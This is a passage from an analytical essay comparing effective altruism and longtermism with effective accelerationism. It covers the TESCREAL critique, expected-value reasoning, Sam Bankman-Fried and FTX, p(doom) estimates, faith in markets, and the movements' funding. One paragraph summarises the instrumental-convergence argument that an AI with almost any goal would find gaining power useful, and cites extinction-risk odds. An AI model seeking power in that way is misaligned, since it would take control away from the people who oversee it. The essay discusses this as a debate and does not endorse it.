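If the second factor stayed positive and constant, more energy would always mean more wellbeing. But the factor would be zero if machines that feel nothing filled the galaxy, and negative if most of the minds there suffered. In the negative case, using more energy would make things worse, and the Kardashev scale would not show this because it measures only energy use. Effective altruists have taken the possibility of a negative future seriously. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, published on the movement's website, adds up the welfare of all beings and counts extra lives that go badly as a loss. On that view, nearly all the "expected value or disvalue" of the future lies in scenarios where people or their successors settle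 space.

Longtermists have also moved away from treating survival as enough. *Better Futures*, a series of essays from Forethought, the research centre where MacAskill now works, separates surviving from flourishing and argues that the two deserve similar priority. By that standard, a civilisation could spread across the stars and still fall short. Some longtermists also value things other than pleasure. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found that Ord's reasons for protecting the future mix classical utilitarianism with an appeal to "ideal goods". Ord and MacAskill have both suggested that humanity, once safe, should take a long time to work out what is worth aiming for, whereas Verdon thinks physics has already answered that question.

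Torres replies that the two visions are indistinguishable "in practice". This is fair for the early stages, since both futures need spacecraft, enormous amounts of energy and very capable machines. They would differ when someone had to decide whether to send out machines that might not be conscious. A longtermist would have a strong reason to wait until it was known whether the machines were conscious, but an accelerationist who believed the e/acc notes would not.

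### Accelerationists about everything else

Ord rejected a "grand strategy of haste" for longtermists. The expansion of the universe carries some galaxies permanently out of reach every year, but the annual loss is only about one part in five billion. Waiting a century would lose humanity one part in fifty million of what it could ever reach. If the wait cut the risk of extinction by even a tenth of a percentage point, the expected gain would be 50,000 times the loss. *The Precipice* argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and that people must deal with the risks first. Verdon, who puts the risk from AGI at about zero, thinks a delay would gain nothing.

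*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) reads Andreessen's manifesto as turning the development of AI into "a longtermist obligation", and puts it beside OpenAI's talk of "massive risks" as another use of an uncertain future to justify sacrifices now. But the deaths that Andreessen says AI could prevent, from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, are mostly deaths of people alive today or soon to be born. Those people have the most to lose from a delay, which would make little difference to the trillions who might live later. The vision of the far future that Torres thinks unites the movements is therefore a better argument for patience than for speed.

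Longtermism doesn't always slow things down. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, finds that longtermism can support criticism of technology because of existential risk, or present AGI as necessary for humanity's long-term future.

The two sides also disagree about the state. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises e/acc as the belief that everything good comes from growth and that human wants are infinite. It finds the movement's "blind faith in markets" more worrying than its faith in technology. Longtermists don't share that faith in markets on AGI. Torres replies that this is an exception to their generally libertarian outlook, and the best evidence for this comes from the doomers.

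Someone on Twitter asked whether there was an "e/acc for everything but nukes, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance". Rob Bensinger, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the term for this was "doomer". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days after Altman's dismissal, called himself a doomer and "basically e/acc on literally everything except the attempt to build a human level" AI. Torres adds that Yudkowsky founded Bensinger's institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose stated mission was to speed up AI.

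These remarks show that people can fear AGI and love almost every other technology. But they come from two people close to AI safety, so they can't establish what longtermists in general think about taxes, welfare or pollution. Both camps also expect AGI to transform everything else, so their disagreement about it outweighs any agreement about the rest.

Brennan doubts that Andreessen belongs in this group. They told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to be transformative "the same way the internet was." Many people in AI safety expect it to be able to kill everyone or turn the asteroid belt into a home for immortals. If Brennan is right, Andreessen, the most famous accelerationist, expects a much more ordinary future than the people he attacks do.

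### The TESCREAL bundle and its critics

Gebru and Torres put the family resemblance into a larger theory in "The TESCREAL Bundle", a paper they published in the journal First Monday in 2024. The acronym joins seven outlooks:

- transhumanism, the wish to use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind
- Extropianism, a libertarian form of transhumanism from the 1990s
- singularitarianism, the belief that superhuman AI is coming and that people should help it along
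- cosmism, the hope of merging with machines and remaking the galaxies
- rationalism
- effective altruism
- longtermism

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes the original paper's methods. The paper draws on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting that traces money and connections between organisations, and histories of eugenics. It distinguishes a first wave of eugenics, which tried to control who had children, from a second that began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to "improve" people within a generation. It presents the bundle as an example of the second wave.

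They say the seven outlooks can all be traced back through transhumanism to eugenics. They also see in all seven a belief in both utopia and apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes (including an obsession with IQ), and great influence backed by billionaires. They argue that these ideas drive the race to build AGI, although many people who work on AGI don't hold them. Torres's later encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, dates the movement to the early 1990s and traces some of its roots to nineteenth-century Russia.

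Effective accelerationism has no letter in the acronym TESCREAL, but Torres thinks it doesn't need one, because accelerationists and doomers are both variants of the same movement. There is good evidence that e/acc descends from Extropianism. Verdon's company, Extropic, takes its name from a word the Extropians made popular. Giulio Prisco, who belonged to the older scene, wrote in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that e/acc is about "all the things we used to discuss in the extropian mailing lists". In a conversation transcribed as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon described his own "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent". He then said that he and his friends had bonded by "ripping on EAs and AI safety", so e/acc had both transhumanist leanings and a quarrel with EA from the start. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI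 Dreams and Nightmares*, also reports that Andreessen for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, but this reads like a joke at the critics' expense.

A shared origin can explain why two movements use the same words, but it doesn't show that their members want the same things now. If Gebru and Torres are right that both movements have roots in eugenics, readers have reason to look for its prejudices in both, but the roots alone don't prove that the prejudices are there.

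Brennan's main objection in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* is that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of its participants. A medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats arguing would notice that they agree about elections and free speech, and might call both sides "liberal democrats". Their agreement would be useful to know about, but they would still be two parties. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen can argue with each other because both assume that AI is among the most important technologies and that human minds are not unique. An effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist.

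This is a fair complaint about people who use the acronym as if anyone who held one of the seven outlooks held them all, but it is less damaging to the claim of a common vision. Most Republicans and Democrats do believe in elections, and a monarchist would have good reason to class them together. Brennan also says that TESCREALists usually have "a very concrete vision of the future they want", with colonies among the stars, nonhuman minds and immortality, which is close to what Torres says they share. Brennan mostly disputes how many people hold this vision and whether holding it makes anyone dangerous.

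James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh object to the TESCREAL label from the left. Their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" argues that the label links thinkers, donors and institutions the way a conspiracy theory does, and hides the progressive wing of each of these philosophies. They were still making this objection in November 2025, on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times*.

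"Conspiracy" is too strong a word for an argument based largely on published writings and open friendships. But Hughes and Sennesh are right that a picture of the future doesn't determine a person's politics. Iain M. Banks, a socialist, wrote novels about the Culture, a civilisation spread across the galaxy where friendly AIs run things and nobody needs money. So Torres needs separate evidence for calling both movements libertarian and pro-capitalist.

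Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies AI, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL thesis is "highly polemical" and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. His criticism matters more for the claim that these ideas started the AGI race than for the comparison of goals, because two movements could want the same future even if neither had much to do with the founding of OpenAI.

### A donor who buys malaria nets

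Torres accepts that the claim that the two movements share a vision of the future doesn't fit some effective altruists. A nurse, for example, might join because of Peter Singer's drowning child argument, give a tenth of her salary to buy malaria nets, and have no opinion about AGI or other galaxies.

The claim leaves out more or less of the movement depending on whether one counts leaders, money or members. Torres writes that most of the grantmakers, like the leaders, shifted towards longtermist causes. Brennan replies that large funders such as Open Philanthropy spread their money across causes to help both present and future people. Both statements can be true, because a foundation can shift towards AI and still pay for bed nets. Neither writer says what share of the money goes to each cause, so their dispute doesn't show whether the nurse is typical.

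Individuals don't divide neatly either. Brennan describes people who work on preventing engineered pandemics and donate a fifth of their salaries for malaria nets. Brennan explains why a longtermist might do this by comparing it to picking apples, where it is better to take the easy ones from many trees than to strip a single tree, however many apples it has. Brennan adds that what helps people now usually helps humanity later too, since a healthy, educated population will cope better with whatever comes.

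Some accelerationists have aims like the nurse's. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What is up with e/acc* thinks that most of the movement is apolitical, likes new technology and expects it to give everyone longer and better lives. To them, slowing AI looks like banning penicillin. Another commenter disagreed, saying that many accelerationists, including Verdon, seemed to welcome AI as humanity's successor. Neither had surveyed the movement, but Tan's "human abundance" fits the first description well. An accelerationist of this kind and the nurse with her nets both want fewer people to die of preventable causes, and they may never think about the year one million. They may have more in common with each other than with the founders of their own movements.

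### AGI and the harms of the present

Leaders on both sides believe that very powerful AI may be close. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he now works on "AGI preparedness", which means taking seriously the possibility of human-level AI within about five years. The founders of e/acc consider AGI one of the movement's goals. In 2023 White and Torres both treated such talk as a distraction from harms that AI was already causing.

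Part of their objection was that AGI was too speculative to deserve so much attention. That has become less plausible. By late 2026, AI systems were proving famous mathematical conjectures and finishing programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so it no longer makes sense to dismiss planning for machines that do most intellectual work as science fiction. Critics can still argue that AGI is a bad goal, as *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) does, because that argument doesn't depend on AGI being far away.

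Progress in what AI can do doesn't settle how dangerous it is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a well-known argument for expecting catastrophe, which is that gaining power would be useful to an AI with almost any goal. The paper points out that if the leading arguments of this kind fail, the immediate harms of AI become relatively more important, as do poverty, global health and climate change. A critic can therefore be impressed by the newest systems and still think longtermists have their priorities wrong.

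The other part of the objection, about accountability, has held up much better. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system advertised for every purpose, because nobody can list everything it should and shouldn't do. More capable systems make that list longer, so this argument is stronger now than when they made it. Jaiswal also reports their charge that companies building AGI present themselves as guardians of humanity's future while they release unsafe products and gather power. The abstract on the *The TESCREAL Bundle* page of DAIR, Gebru's research institute, accuses them of using the language of safety to "evade accountability". In November 2026, *Whose Safety?* used the TESCREAL thesis to ask whom AI safety is for. It argues that these promises of a better future for humanity leave out Black and marginalised people.

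The word "distraction" implies that legislators would have protected data workers if they had never heard of extinction risk, and these arguments don't show that. Governments also neglect badly paid workers in many industries that nobody expects to cause extinction. Work on one concern can also help the other, since inspectors who are allowed to test a model for dangerous abilities can test it for bias at the same time. The critics have a stronger case against particular companies. If a company warns of extinction but won't say what it pays the people who label its data, their complaint is fair, however close AGI may be.

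## Whether either doctrine can justify anything

White's charge that both doctrines are excuses starts from the claim that their followers judge an act right whenever its good results outweigh its bad ones. People who reason this way can approve of nearly anything by changing what they expect the results to be. Followers of both movements do sometimes weigh results this way, and the standard method is to calculate expected value.

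### Expected value

The expected value of an act is the average result it would have if someone could repeat it many times. To find it, you multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the answers. A project with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 90% chance of saving none has an expected value of 100 lives. By this measure it beats a project that is certain to save 50, even though it will probably save no one. Effective altruists rely on expected value to compare safe charities with long shots. Accelerationists use it more loosely when they argue that AI will bring benefits so large that no delay is justified.

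One of White's examples in Citation Needed shows how such a calculation can become an excuse. If someone's time is precious because she gives away what she earns, it seems logical for her to hire a cleaner, order takeout every night and never take the bus. Suppose a banker earns $300 an hour, donates half of it, and pays a cleaner $40 to save her an hour. Charity gains $150 if she works that hour but nothing if she watches television, so the calculation supports hiring the cleaner only if she works. Because nobody checks, she can use it as an excuse even when she doesn't.

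White also criticises MacAskill for urging people not to boycott sweatshops, on the ground that sweatshops benefit people in poor countries. That argument depends on what other work is available, which economists can study, and it could be wrong for a particular factory. Even where it is right, it is only an argument against boycotts, and doesn't excuse the owner for paying so little.

### A bet on the whole world

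A harder case is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the FTX exchange and for a time effective altruism's most famous donor. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him in January 2022 for *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler. Bankman-Fried described himself as a fairly pure follower of Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who held that the right act is the one that produces the most total happiness. On this view, he said, "you turn things into numbers, and you decide which number is the biggest". Cowen asked whether a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare, judging a gamble only by its expected value, however large the gamble. Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that a Benthamite should.

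Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried never gave a plain yes. He first checked that the two Earths would be in separate universes, since otherwise people might have settled the second one anyway. He also wondered how anyone could know that the offer was real, but agreed to "take the pure hypothetical". When Cowen said that repeated play would surely leave nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

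If the world is worth 1 at the start, each round multiplies its expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. The results after several rounds are:

| Rounds | Value if the world survives | Chance that it survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |

After ten rounds the expected value has risen by about a fifth, and the chance that anyone is alive is about 1 in 840. The whole gain comes from the one case in which people survive and there are 1,024 Earths. A risk-neutral player would still play an eleventh round.

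Cowen compared this to the St. Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a coin game whose prize doubles with every toss. The game's average payoff is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay much to play. The usual explanation is that money matters less to people the more of it they have. A Benthamite cannot easily apply this explanation to happiness, because the second eight billion people enjoy their lives as much as the first eight billion.

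The result is a serious objection to maximising expected happiness without limit, but it supports White's argument less than it seems to. She complains that followers can use the doctrine to justify whatever they want, whereas here it leads to one definite conclusion, which hardly anyone wants.

The caveats that Bankman-Fried brushed aside make it possible to justify either taking the bet or refusing it. To make even one round worth playing, the second Earth has to add at least 96% as much value as the first. A one-in-twenty chance that people would have settled it anyway would be enough, by his own first caveat, to make him refuse. The odds matter just as much. With a 49% chance of doubling instead of 51%, each round would lower the expected value by 2%. Cowen stated the odds, but people taking real gambles have to estimate them, and nobody can tell 51% from 49% for something that happens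 once, so a person who wants to take the risk can easily settle on the higher number.

Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, returned to the exchange after Lewis Kaplan, the judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud, described him as a man "willing to flip a coin" over the continued existence of life on Earth. But Cowen's game leaves out what made the fraud a crime, because it has no customers and the player has not promised to keep anyone's money safe. To get from the game to the fraud, a gambler also has to believe that good results can excuse stealing.

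### What effective altruists rule out

Leading effective altruists had rejected that belief before FTX collapsed in November 2022. MacAskill argued in *What We Owe The Future*, published that August, that calculations in favour of doing harm for a good cause are almost never right in practice. 80,000 Hours had long advised people against taking seriously harmful jobs, even to earn money for charity. White therefore needed to take more care with her example of someone who joins a weapons manufacturer to give away the salary, because taking that job would go against the movement's own career advice if it does serious harm.

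These limits fit the theory better than critics sometimes allow. Suppose a trader secretly stakes $100 million of customers' deposits on a 60% chance of doubling the money, intending to give any profit to charity. The bet's expected value is $120 million, which is more than the stake, but that calculation does not include the harm to customers if the bet fails, the damage to every honest charity associated with the trader, or the likelihood that someone hoping to win has overestimated the odds. A person who knows that people make such mistakes may get better results by following a firm rule against fraud than by judging each case separately.

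However, people who follow a rule because of its results can justify breaking it when the results seem important enough. "Almost never" allows exceptions, and someone who thinks humanity's survival is at stake is likely to believe he has found one. This problem is worse for longtermists than for people who buy malaria nets, because longtermists think the stakes include everyone who might ever live.

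A further safeguard is moral uncertainty, the idea that people should allow for the chance that their moral theory is wrong. A man might be 80% confident that only results matter, and give a 20% chance to a theory on which fraud is a grave wrong. If a fraud scores +10 on the first theory, because of the good he will do with the money, and −100 on the second, the average is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so he should not commit it even though he thinks it is probably right. MacAskill and Ord have both worked on this approach, which brings people who decide by calculation closer to ordinary morality.

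This result also depends entirely on the numbers chosen, and no one knows how to convert the wrongness of fraud on one theory into units of happiness on another. If the man scores the fraud at −30 instead of −100, the average becomes +2 and the calculation supports the fraud again. Moral uncertainty will restrain someone who wants it to, but someone determined to deceive himself can get round it by changing the scores.

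Very small probabilities cause similar trouble. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the effective altruists' discussion site, argues that even a 1% chance of developing technology within a decade that humanity might not survive is a credible risk, and calls for urgent research and precautions. This advice is moderate, and people insure their houses against much less likely disasters. But if the possible gain is large enough, the same method of multiplying it by its probability can justify terrible acts on a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. Philosophers call such arguments "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades his victim to hand over a wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Most effective altruists treat these arguments as a sign that something has gone wrong with the theory, but they don't agree on where it goes wrong.

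Bankman-Fried said less about limits when Cowen asked him on Conversations with Tyler which implications of Benthamism he couldn't accept. He said his answer was somewhere between "I don't believe them" and wanting to take "a long, hard look" at himself if he did, then moved on to the mathematics of infinity. In the week after FTX collapsed, 80,000 Hours added a note to its own interview with him, which had presented him as a good example of an ambitious career: "To say the least, we no longer endorse that." The episode shows that the stated limits did little to make his admirers suspicious of a man who took enormous risks on principle. The limits may still have been sincere, since people also steal from companies with strict rules against theft.

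### The price of delay

The accelerationist counterpart to Cowen's bet is Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder. In the manifesto, Andreessen calls AI "a universal problem solver" and says that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. His accusation resembles Singer's argument about the drowning child, because both men blame people for deaths they could have prevented. Andreessen can add that a regulator does worse than someone who walks past the child, because the regulator holds back a willing rescuer. But the case is different if AI might kill everybody else, and Meyer asked in Fortune (2023) about the lives that it could "just as theoretically end".

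A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that a faster path saves one million people who would otherwise have died, but adds a probability *p* of killing all eight billion people alive. If lives saved and lost are the only thing that counts, the faster path is worth taking when

*p* × 8,000,000,000 < 1,000,000

which means that *p* must be below 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000. At a probability of 10%, the expected loss would be 800 million lives, or 800 times the gain.

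One million lives may be too low an estimate. About 60 million people die every year, so if AI could prevent every death, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths, and the limit would rise to 0.75%. That is about the strongest case anyone could make for moving a year faster based on the lives it would save, and it still fails if moving faster adds a 1% risk of killing everyone. Counting the people who might live later would lower the limit again, unless moving faster also made their existence more likely.

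Many AI researchers put the danger far above these limits. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported odds of catastrophe of 10%, 20% and sometimes much more. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune (2026). These figures cover the whole danger, though, and *p* is only the part that haste adds. If slowing down removed a hundredth of a 10% risk, *p* would be 0.1%. That is eight times the limit when a million lives are at stake, but well under the limit for 60 million. An accelerationist could also argue that delay adds risks, such as a more reckless government developing advanced AI first, in which case *p* might be negative.

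Nobody can measure *p* this finely. There is "no scientific way" to determine the odds, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and some people who quote a "p(doom)" mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune that the chance of extinction was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. Her answer is consistent with a risk of one in ten or one in a million.

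Andreessen's side easily wins the argument if the probability of an AI catastrophe is "zero or near zero", the estimate usually associated with Verdon. But when Lex Fridman asked Verdon for a number on his podcast, Verdon said "I don't have a p(doom)" and called such figures sloppy. He argued that the world is too chaotic for anyone to calculate the odds, since people who could "would be very rich trading on the stock market", and that people have evolved to dwell on frightening futures and overlook the rest.

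He also said he asks doomers to trace the chain of events that would lead to disaster and give a probability for each step. The request is reasonable, but the resulting estimates are less conclusive than he suggests. If a disaster needs five steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the total is about 3%. If each has a 10% chance, the total is 0.001%. The total equals the 0.0125% limit when each step has a chance of about 17%, and two sensible people could easily disagree about whether a step is nearer to 10% or 50%. There may also be more than one route to disaster, and the chances of separate routes add up.

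Verdon's doubts about prediction also apply to good futures. He described the possible gains from AI as "unimaginable" and said that responsibility to future people requires pursuing them. But if the world is too chaotic for anyone to estimate AI's harms, nobody should be able to count on its gains either. He avoids this problem by treating the laws of physics as evidence that growth will prevail, which is the weakest part of his philosophy. Without that step, he has no grounds for saying that developing AI faster saves more lives than it risks, and Andreessen has no grounds for calling the deaths caused by delay a form of murder.

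### Trust in markets

Verdon's main safeguard is competition. When Fridman asked whether there was any argument for caution, Verdon replied that "the market will exhibit caution", because companies and consumers don't put money into things that have "negative utility to them". He compared this to the domestication of wolves, arguing that people pay to run the AI systems that serve them well and stop running the others, so over time the systems become more like dogs. Fridman objected that markets contain liars and that buyers often lack information. Verdon said this was why society needs freedom of speech and information.

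Andreessen relies on the same mechanism, writing that a seller whose buyers fail to show up "either learns and changes" or leaves the market. This works well for bad restaurants, but much less well when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer, as pollution does. Verdon inadvertently concedes this with the phrase "to them". The mechanism fails completely if the first serious mistake kills the customers, so the faith in adaptation that the founders ask for in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes sense only for mistakes that someone survives.

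Trust in markets rules some things out, contrary to White's premise. A founder who lobbies for a licence that keeps competitors out can't defend the lobbying on accelerationist grounds, however rich it makes him. Verdon named the concentration of AI in very few hands as one of the biggest existential risks, and Andreessen attacks monopolies and cartels in his manifesto. The doctrine is much more permissive about what a company does within a competitive market. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value, and concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". By that reasoning, a founder who makes a billion dollars has given the world about fifty billion. The maker of an addictive gambling app could use the same argument, even though an average over many technologies doesn't show how much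 any one of them benefits the world.

### Misuse and convenience

Defenders of either movement can answer that people have misused almost every moral theory. Slaveholders appealed to the right of property, and crusaders to the will of God. The rich can also justify keeping their wealth more easily by ordinary morality than by effective altruism, because most people think that someone who earned money honestly may keep it. A billionaire looking for a comfortable doctrine would have little reason to choose Singer's, which implies that he is letting children die by keeping money he could give away.

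The reply is strong, but calculation has a weakness of its own, because a person can excuse fraud by expected value just by changing a probability in his head. Under a plain rule against fraud, he would have to break the rule or twist its meaning, and others could usually see him do it. White's premise is sound for calculations with private, uncheckable inputs, but overstated as a claim about everything effective altruists and accelerationists believe. A donor who compares two malaria charities, for example, uses death rates that other people can look up.

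A person who states her estimates before acting, and says what would change her mind, gives other people a way to show that she was wrong or inconsistent. If she produces the estimates only afterwards, her critics have good reason to suspect that she chose them to justify what she had already done.

White also calls the belief in imminent AGI "incredibly convenient" for those who stand to profit from AI. Rejecting it for that reason alone would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of its evidence. Smoke alarm sellers profit when people worry about fire, but this doesn't show that the worry is unfounded.

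People's motives matter when others have only their word to go on. Nobody can check *p* directly, so the public has to rely heavily on the judgement of people with something to gain. Verdon's hardware business gives him a reason to prefer a low estimate, and a researcher paid by a fund for preventing extinction has a reason to prefer a high one. Neither is necessarily wrong, but their incentives give outsiders a reason to examine the arguments and give less weight to the number.

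## Whether each movement serves the pursuit of wealth

People who accuse a movement of serving the pursuit of wealth may mean that its members want money for themselves, that they see getting rich as a means to another end, or that the movement depends on rich supporters' money. Any of these can be true without the others. A monastery may depend on a wealthy patron while its monks own nothing, and a trader may seek a high salary in order to give most of it away.

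Critics often confuse these meanings. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) accuses Silicon Valley's elite of embracing effective altruism because it justified hoarding wealth. The existence of rich donors can't prove this, because they aren't hoarding the money they give away.

### Earning to give

Earning to give means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. Early effective altruists recommended it by comparing two jobs. Suppose a graduate could earn $50,000 a year at a charity or $300,000 at a trading firm. If she takes the trading job and donates half her salary, the charity can hire three people instead of her.

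The argument also assumes that if she refuses the job, the trading firm will hire someone else who will do much the same work and probably give less to charity. She therefore adds little to whatever harm the firm does. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, points to a paper in which MacAskill extended this reasoning to working for what he called "immoral organizations" in order to give more. Torres infers that effective altruists think taking part in something immoral is fine if it pays for enough good. That inference is harsher than the career advice from 80,000 Hours supports, since it warned people against seriously harmful jobs. Still, the danger Torres identifies is real, because almost anyone in a dishonest firm can tell himself that someone else would have done the work.

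Earning to give treats wealth as a means, and the earner gives up money only for as long as she keeps donating. If, to take an invented figure, one in ten of those still committed lost interest each year, about 35% would still be donating after ten years. The rest would have kept their careers in finance but stopped giving. People who give every year do some good before they stop, but someone who plans to make a fortune first and give it away at the end may lose interest before doing any.

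White wrote in Citation Needed that effective altruists widely believe a lucrative job is better than charity work. This was out of date as an account of the movement's career advice. By 2015 the leaders of 80,000 Hours were saying that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term, because the causes they favoured needed skilled staff more than money. They still recommended earning to give to people whose talents suited it.

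### Sam Bankman-Fried

The most famous person to earn to give was Bankman-Fried. According to Torres, MacAskill persuaded him to take this path after a lunch in 2012. Bankman-Fried joined Jane Street, a trading firm, and later became a billionaire in cryptocurrency. In November 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud over the loss of FTX customers' money, and he is serving a 25-year prison sentence.

The movement's leaders encouraged his pursuit of wealth and came to rely on his money. Admirers described him as a billionaire with simple habits, but Torres lists private jets, a $35 million penthouse and $300 million of property in the Bahamas. Torres accuses MacAskill and others of lying about how he lived. The purchases prove that the story was false, but some of the people who repeated it may not have known that.

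White wrote that Bankman-Fried enjoyed a philanthropist's reputation "without ever seeming to actually donate much" of his wealth. The figures support this. His Future Fund, which backed longtermist projects, had committed about $160 million by September 2022, a large sum for a small field but less than 1% of the roughly $26 billion Forbes estimated he was worth at his peak.

Of all the rich followers of either movement, Sam Bankman-Fried fits White's justification claim best. Effective altruism gave him a reputation for goodness that other cryptocurrency billionaires lacked, and he paid little for it. One fraudster's conduct can't establish what thousands of other members want, but the leaders' trust in him does reflect on them. A great deal of their money depended on his honesty, and he was exposed only after a run on his exchange.

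### A manor house near Oxford

In 2022 Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house outside Oxford, to host conferences. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, paid for it with a grant. White gives the price as £15 million and Torres as $18.5 million, roughly the same amount. Torres says most effective altruists heard of the purchase only because Torres posted about it on Twitter.

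If preventing one death from malaria costs about $5,000, as common estimates for the best charities suggest, the money spent on the house could have prevented 3,700 deaths. This comparison overstates the cost of the house, though, because Effective Ventures could resell it, and put it on the market in 2024. The cost was the upkeep, any loss on the sale, and whatever good the money could have done in the meantime.

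The organisers thought a conference that persuaded a few able people to change careers could do more good than many bed nets. Torres connects the house with a New Yorker writer's summary of this attitude, that it was worth spending thousands "to recruit the next Sam Bankman-Fried". The New Yorker published that profile in August 2022, months before the purchase became widely known, so it is better evidence about the movement's spending on recruitment in general. It still reflects badly on the movement, because the spending was meant to bring in another rich donor.

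Effective altruists bought Wytham Abbey as a place to hold conferences, which is more like a university paying for a handsome building than a billionaire buying a second home. But the people who judged that good conferences needed a manor house were likely to enjoy attending them, and they justified the purchase with an estimate of future benefits that outsiders couldn't check.

Torres makes a similar complaint about MacAskill, who says he gives away half his income. MacAskill promoted *What We Owe The Future* with a budget of up to $10 million from rich supporters, and celebrated its release at a restaurant that charged more than $400 a head. The publicity budget doesn't contradict his claim about giving, because it wasn't part of his income. But rich friends can provide a man on a modest salary with things he could never afford, which wouldn't appear on his tax return.

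### The movement's largest donors

After FTX collapsed, effective altruists depended even more on Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's grant-making organisation, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), has directed more than $8 billion to charitable causes since 2014, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The causes include global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the effective altruism community itself. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which finds and funds charities for the world's poorest people, to $1 billion.

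Moskovitz was already rich from Facebook, so he didn't need effective altruism to make his fortune. He invested early in Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Pollard reports that he and his wife moved this stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally.

Moskovitz is still a billionaire, so he isn't quite the repentant rich man White asked for. But he and Tuna have given up billions, which is hard to explain if the doctrine is mainly an excuse for being rich.

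Depending on a generous donor can harm a movement, because its members then have reason not to ask how he made his money or whether his favourite causes deserve so much of it. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that researches wild animal welfare, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis calculates that Coefficient Giving made roughly $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million (about 58%) went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development. These figures largely support Torres in the dispute with Brennan over where the money goes.

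Davis argues that much of the AI money pays for conferences, fellowships and think tanks whose staff are effective altruists. He describes the result as "a self-selecting, insular subculture based around the tech industry" and a safety net for its members. One of his examples is Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, which hired Caroline Ellison after she was convicted for her part in Bankman-Fried's fraud.

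The totals show which causes received money, but not how much went to insiders or whether they did anything useful with it. Paying insiders doesn't prove that a cause exists for their benefit, since cancer charities also pay oncologists. Many AI safety researchers could also earn more at the companies they worry about. The stronger part of Davis's complaint is about judgement. In a small community, the people who award grants, receive them and assess the results are often friends, and they may all overrate the same kind of work.

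He is less convincing when he says that AI safety no longer meets the movement's test of neglectedness because Anthropic is worth some $1.5 trillion. Investors paid for a share in the company's future profits, most of which will come from selling AI. Their money doesn't fund people who want to regulate Anthropic or stop it. His doubt about tractability is more serious. If researchers have no dependable plan for making AI safe, another $490 million may not produce one. Effective altruists can answer that somebody has to look for a plan. Coefficient Giving's larger commitment to GiveWell also suggests that its managers don't intend to abandon the poor.

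### The Anthropic fortunes

Anthropic has made much larger fortunes for people with ties to the movement. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and many of its early staff came from effective altruism (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, became involved with GiveWell in 2008. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz 2026) describes a 2010 blog post in which Amodei, deciding where to give $10,000, leaned at first towards preventing tuberculosis in adults over vaccinating children, because he thought an adult's death perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. His sister Daniela, the company's president, married GiveWell's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky. On their 2017 wedding site, the couple called themselves "both excited about effective altruism".

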